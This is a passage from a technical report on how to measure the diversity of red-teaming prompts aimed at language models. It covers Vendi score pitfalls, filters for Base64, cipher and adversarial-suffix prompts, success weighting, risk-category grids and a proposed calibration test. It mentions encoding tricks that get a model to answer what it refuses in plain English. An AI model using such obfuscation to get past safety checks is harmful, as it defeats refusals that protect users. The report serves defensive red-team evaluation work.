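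Group size also limits the Vendi score, which can't exceed the number of items. A group of eight Hmong prompts can't score above 8, however varied they are. To compare groups of different sizes, the tester can draw many random samples of the same size from each group and average each group's scores.

Grouping can also control for prompt length. In the experiment by Tava, a generator lost variety as it trained. At the start, the average distance between attacks that made the same request was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. The attacks then grew to between 1.16 and 2.07 times their original average length, so greater length could explain some of the lost diversity.

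To control for length, Tava sorted the pairs of attacks into three bands by average length (under 184 characters, 184 to 243, and 244 or more) and compared distances before and after training within each band. With this matching, the three runs kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their original distance, compared with 61% to 63% without it. Most of the decline remained, but it was less certain. The study required the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 75%, and none of the three runs would have met that requirement with length matching. The control is also incomplete, because the longest band has no upper limit and held at least 92% of the trained pairs in two of the runs for much of the training.

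If a set includes encoded prompts, the tester should match prompts by their decoded length. A 140-character question becomes 188 characters in Base64, which would put it in a higher length band although its wording is the same. If the encoder truncates its input, it is also worth recording each prompt's length in encoder tokens.

### Filtering out unreadable text

If coded and nonsense prompts distort the score, a tester could remove them before computing it. The gibberish penalty used in training novelty-seeking generators relies on the same idea. The characters-per-token test from *Broken-Token*, which flags a text whose tokens are too short on average, takes less compute because it needs no classifier.

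Zychlinski and Kainan tested it on 19,816 plain prompts from seven public collections and about 102,000 coded versions, with the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy across all codes was 99.7% to 99.9%. Reversed text was slightly harder to detect, at 99.1% to 99.7%.

The accuracy figures don't separate plain prompts wrongly flagged from coded prompts missed, but they allow an estimate. With any one tokenizer, the filter is equally accurate on Base64, the Caesar cipher, leetspeak and binary, which suggests that the errors are mostly the same plain prompts each time. About half the prompts in each comparison are plain, so the filter would reject roughly 0.4% of plain English prompts with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 1.2% with Gemma 3's. New text would probably produce somewhat more errors, because the cut-offs seem to have been chosen on the same prompts used to measure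 accuracy.

The method works on texts as short as about three tokens, so Zychlinski and Kainan also suggest sliding a five-token window along a prompt to find a coded passage inside readable text. The window could easily miss adversarial suffixes, because a suffix search picks entries from the target model's vocabulary and can pick long ones. A perplexity filter is a better choice for suffixes, since it blocked most suffix attacks in tests by Chu and colleagues. But perplexity alone did not clearly separate coded prompts from plain ones in Zychlinski and Kainan's comparison on three small models.

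Legitimate languages are the main problem. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the test became much worse at telling coded text from ordinary text in languages such as Chinese and Arabic. They propose running GPT-2's tokenizer first. It usually splits a Chinese character into several tokens, and each of these decodes to at least one character, even if only a placeholder. The decoded pieces are then longer in total than the text:

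ratio = (total length of the decoded tokens) / (length of the text)

The ratio is 1 for text in the Latin alphabet and above 1 for Chinese or Arabic. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so its ratio is at least 2. Software can use the ratio to recognise such scripts and exempt them from the cut-off.

The exemption doesn't help low-resource languages that use the Latin alphabet. Swahili, Zulu and Hmong have a ratio of about 1, so the ordinary cut-off applies, although tokenizers tend to break their words into short pieces. The four models' cut-offs lie between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token. The 16-character Swahili question "Hoteli iko wapi?" passes all four if a tokenizer splits it into five tokens, an average of 3.2, but fails all four if it is split into six, an average of 2.67. Before using such a filter on a multilingual set, a tester should run it on a few hundred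 ordinary sentences in each language, for example from FLORES-200, and publish the share it rejects.

Tava counted an attack as valid if it had at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and didn't open with a stock refusal. This rule removes a generator's failed outputs, and it rejected at most 2.9% of the trained generators' attacks at any checkpoint. But it doesn't test whether the target model can understand an attack. A random string of 100 letters would pass. A 188-character request written in binary would fail even if the target model could decode and answer it, because at eight digits per character it would be 1,504 characters long.

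Any filter that catches encoded prompts will also remove some that exposed real failures. If a model refuses a question in English but answers it when it is encoded in Base64, the developer needs to know. The filter should decide only which prompts count toward the diversity score. The excluded prompts should stay in the test results, and the tester should report how many were excluded and how many of those succeeded.

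### Weighting by success

Another approach keeps every prompt but gives the set less credit if many of them fail. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, multiply the Vendi score by the average quality of the items:

qVS = [(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n] × VS

They developed it for searches among molecules and materials, where a scientist wants many good candidates that aren't all alike. In red-teaming, sᵢ could be 1 if prompt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, or a judge's rating in between. The tester has to run every prompt against the target model and score the answers, but red-team tests normally do this anyway.

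The weighting does not penalize coded duplicates that succeed. If all ten codings of the bread question succeed, the average quality is 1 and the score stays at 9.6. Ten unrelated English questions of which five succeed would get only 9.6 × 0.5 = 4.8, although they exposed five failures on five topics. Each quality value depends on a single prompt, so it cannot show that two prompts are duplicates. Only the similarity table could record that, and the encoder's similarity values are already wrong.

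A failed nonsense prompt can still raise the score when the Vendi score is multiplied by average quality. Ten successful prompts with a similarity of 0.6 to one another have a Vendi score of 4.24. Adding a random string that fails, with a similarity of 0.1 to the rest, lowers the average quality from 1 to 10/11 but raises the Vendi score to 5.03, so the product rises from 4.24 to 4.57.

Nguyen and Dieng use a stricter version for one of their tasks. They judge a search by the Vendi score of the successful items alone, so a failed string adds nothing. This is the better choice for red-team prompts, although successful duplicates still count in full.

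They also use a general form of the score with an adjustable order q:

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The usual score is the limit as q approaches 1. At q = 0, the score is the number of items, unless some are exact repeats or otherwise redundant. A larger q gives less credit for partial differences, and as q grows without limit, the score approaches one divided by the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is 0.19 for the ten codings, so one question still scores as 5.3 prompts at the strictest setting.

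### Counting risk categories and attack styles

Some researchers replace the embedding similarities, which cause the problem, with labels. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* sorts prompts into a grid of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. Coverage is the share of cells with at least one prompt. Adding a prompt to an occupied cell doesn't change coverage, however far its embedding is from the others. The QD-Score adds up the harm ratings of the most harmful result in each cell.

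The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 assigns each prompt a risk category based on the prompt and the target model's answer, and a general language model assigns the style. In the main experiments, the new method covered 96% to 98% of the grid of risk categories and styles on three target models, compared with 74% to 80% for a rival that considered only the diversity of prompt embeddings. This lead partly follows from the design, because training rewarded the generators for reaching the same cells that the measure counts. To check that the generators had not just learned the quirks of the style judge, the researchers relabelled the styles with a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and recomputed the QD-Score. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 102.2 to 96.2 for the new method and from 80.2 to 71.7 for the rival, and the order stayed the same on all three target models. The researchers acknowledge that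 another list of styles could change the scores and leave that test to future work.

The list has no style for ciphers or encodings, though it includes misspellings, word play, uncommon dialects and straightforward requests, and the judge must answer with only one of the eleven numbers. A judge that can decode Base64 might label the coded bread question a straightforward request, which is correct under the working standard, while one that can't still has to choose a style, perhaps misspellings or uncommon dialects. Ten codings of one question might therefore fill two or three cells, which is still too many but much closer to the truth than 9.6. The measure is also coarse, since twenty quite different role-play prompts in one risk category count the same as one.

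A tester could add two styles, "encoded or translated" and "unreadable", so that the judge doesn't have to pick a style that doesn't fit. Decoding the prompts first would be better, because the judge could then label the strategy each encoded prompt uses.

Using an encoder to assign the labels brings back the original problem. Tava wrote a short description of each of seven strategies, encoded the descriptions and the successful attacks with bge-large-en-v1.5, and gave each attack the label of the closest description. Attacks with a similarity below 0.25 to all seven were to be labelled "Other", but none of the 6,177 successes in the study's main comparison were. This is probably because 0.25 is below the encoder's similarity floor, since the smaller model in the same family gives even unrelated texts a similarity of about 0.52.

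A Base64 string would therefore almost certainly get one of the seven labels, but that label might not be "obfuscation". Although the description of "obfuscation" mentions encoding, the encoder compares meanings, and a coded question about bread doesn't resemble an English sentence about encoding. Obfuscation accounted for one of the untrained generator's 20 successes and for 0.1% of the successes late in training, which may mean that codes were rare or that the labels missed them. Tava calls the labels descriptive and notes that nobody checked them by hand.

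Some scores mix labels with distances. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, define a diversity score for a model's responses to one prompt as the average of three parts:

S = (S_sem + S_lex + S_judge) / 3

S_sem is the mean pairwise distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings. S_lex is the average of the share of distinct words, the variation in length, and one minus Self-BLEU. S_judge is a language model's rating of how many different strategies the responses use, rescaled to 0 to 1.

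For the ten codings of the bread question, S_sem and S_lex might both be 0.9, since the codings share almost no words and differ greatly in length. A judge that decodes all ten would give the lowest rating, 0, for a total of 0.60. Ten English prompts about bread that use ten different strategies might get 0.4 for S_sem, 0.5 for S_lex and the top rating of 1 from the judge. Their total would be 0.63, so the judge's top rating barely makes up for the two parts that reward unfamiliar spelling. If the judge can't decode the codings and gives them a 1 for variety, their total rises to 0.93. Papers that use a composite should therefore report its parts separately.

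The study's results don't show how well the formula works. The formula can't give a value much above 1, but Fang and colleagues report 5.46 for their final model. Their main text also describes the measure differently from their appendix.

### Comparing several encoders

A tester can also repeat the calculation with other encoders and see whether the conclusion holds. This takes little effort and is a sensible check for ordinary text. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, tested a method to stop answers from converging when copies of a language model discuss a creative task before answering. They measured variety with the Vendi score and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and report that the evaluation is robust to the choice of encoder. In a pilot study, annotators judged the new method's answers to be more varied than those of standard debate in 35 of 40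 tasks, and the Vendi score matched the human preference in 88% of cases.

All of this concerned readable text such as essays, stories and ideas. For unreadable prompts, encoders can agree and all be wrong. Compare ten codings of one question with ten different English questions on related topics, again with assumed similarities:

| Encoder | Ten codings of one question | Ten related English questions |
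|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 8.8 (similarity 0.20) | 5.3 (similarity 0.50) |
| gte-large | 2.5 (similarity 0.78) | 2.0 (similarity 0.85) |

The two encoders give very different Vendi scores but rank the sets in the same order. Any encoder that gives coded text its lowest similarity scores will produce the same ranking, because it gives related English questions higher scores. Adding three more encoders of this kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

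Comparing encoders is more useful if they handle unfamiliar text differently. For example, one could use WordPiece and be trained on English, another could use a byte-level tokenizer, and a third could be trained on translations. The tester can rank the prompts by average distance under each encoder and read the ones whose rank changes most. These will often be the codes, translations and nonsense strings, which a person can usually identify within a minute.

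### A calibration test

The checks so far don't show how much of a particular score could come from surface form alone. A simple test, proposed in this report, can estimate this. As far as we know, nobody has tried it on a real set of red-team prompts.

1. Take one harmless request, such as "How do I bake bread?"
2. Write it in k forms, where k is the number of prompts in the red-team set. Use the same languages, codes and suffixes as the set, in the same proportions. Where several prompts share a form, reword the request.
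3. Score these k texts with the same encoder, software and settings. The result is the variety that a single attack can earn.
4. Take k different harmless requests, write them in the same mix of forms, and score them too.

Step 3 gives a baseline. Suppose ten red-team prompts in ten different codes have a Vendi score of 8.5, and the bread question in the same codes scores 8.8. The prompts' high score is then no evidence that they contain more than one attack. Now suppose ten other prompts, all in plain English, score 5.3. Their baseline is ten English rewordings of the bread question, which would score about 2.4 if each pair had a similarity of 0.8. The English set scores lower than the coded set, but there is better evidence of variety in it because its score is well above its baseline.

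Step 4 shows whether the encoder can separate requests at all when they are in these forms. The figures below are Vendi scores for k = 10, calculated from assumed similarities:

| One request in ten forms | Ten requests in the same forms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 8.8 | The encoder scatters all the texts, so the score says nothing about requests |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | All the texts get the same vector, so the score is equally useless |
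| 4.2 | 8.8 | The encoder handles some of the forms, so values up to about 4 are no evidence of variety |
| 1.65 | 8.8 | The encoder merges the forms and separates the requests, so the score is usable |

The tester should use perhaps twenty harmless requests, about as long as the real prompts, and report the range of baselines, since the result for a single request may depend on its length and wording. For example, the bread question in Base64 is short enough for WordPiece software to split into fragments, while a typical red-team prompt in Base64 would become an unknown token. Twenty requests in a hundred forms make only 2,000 short texts, which a small encoder can process in minutes, though getting good translations takes longer.

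Subtracting the baseline from the score doesn't correct it, because neither mean pairwise distance nor the Vendi score is additive. A score above the baseline doesn't prove that the set contains several strategies, since different topics or longer prompts could also have raised it. If the score is below the baseline, the set may contain one attack or several, and somebody has to decode the prompts and read them to find out.
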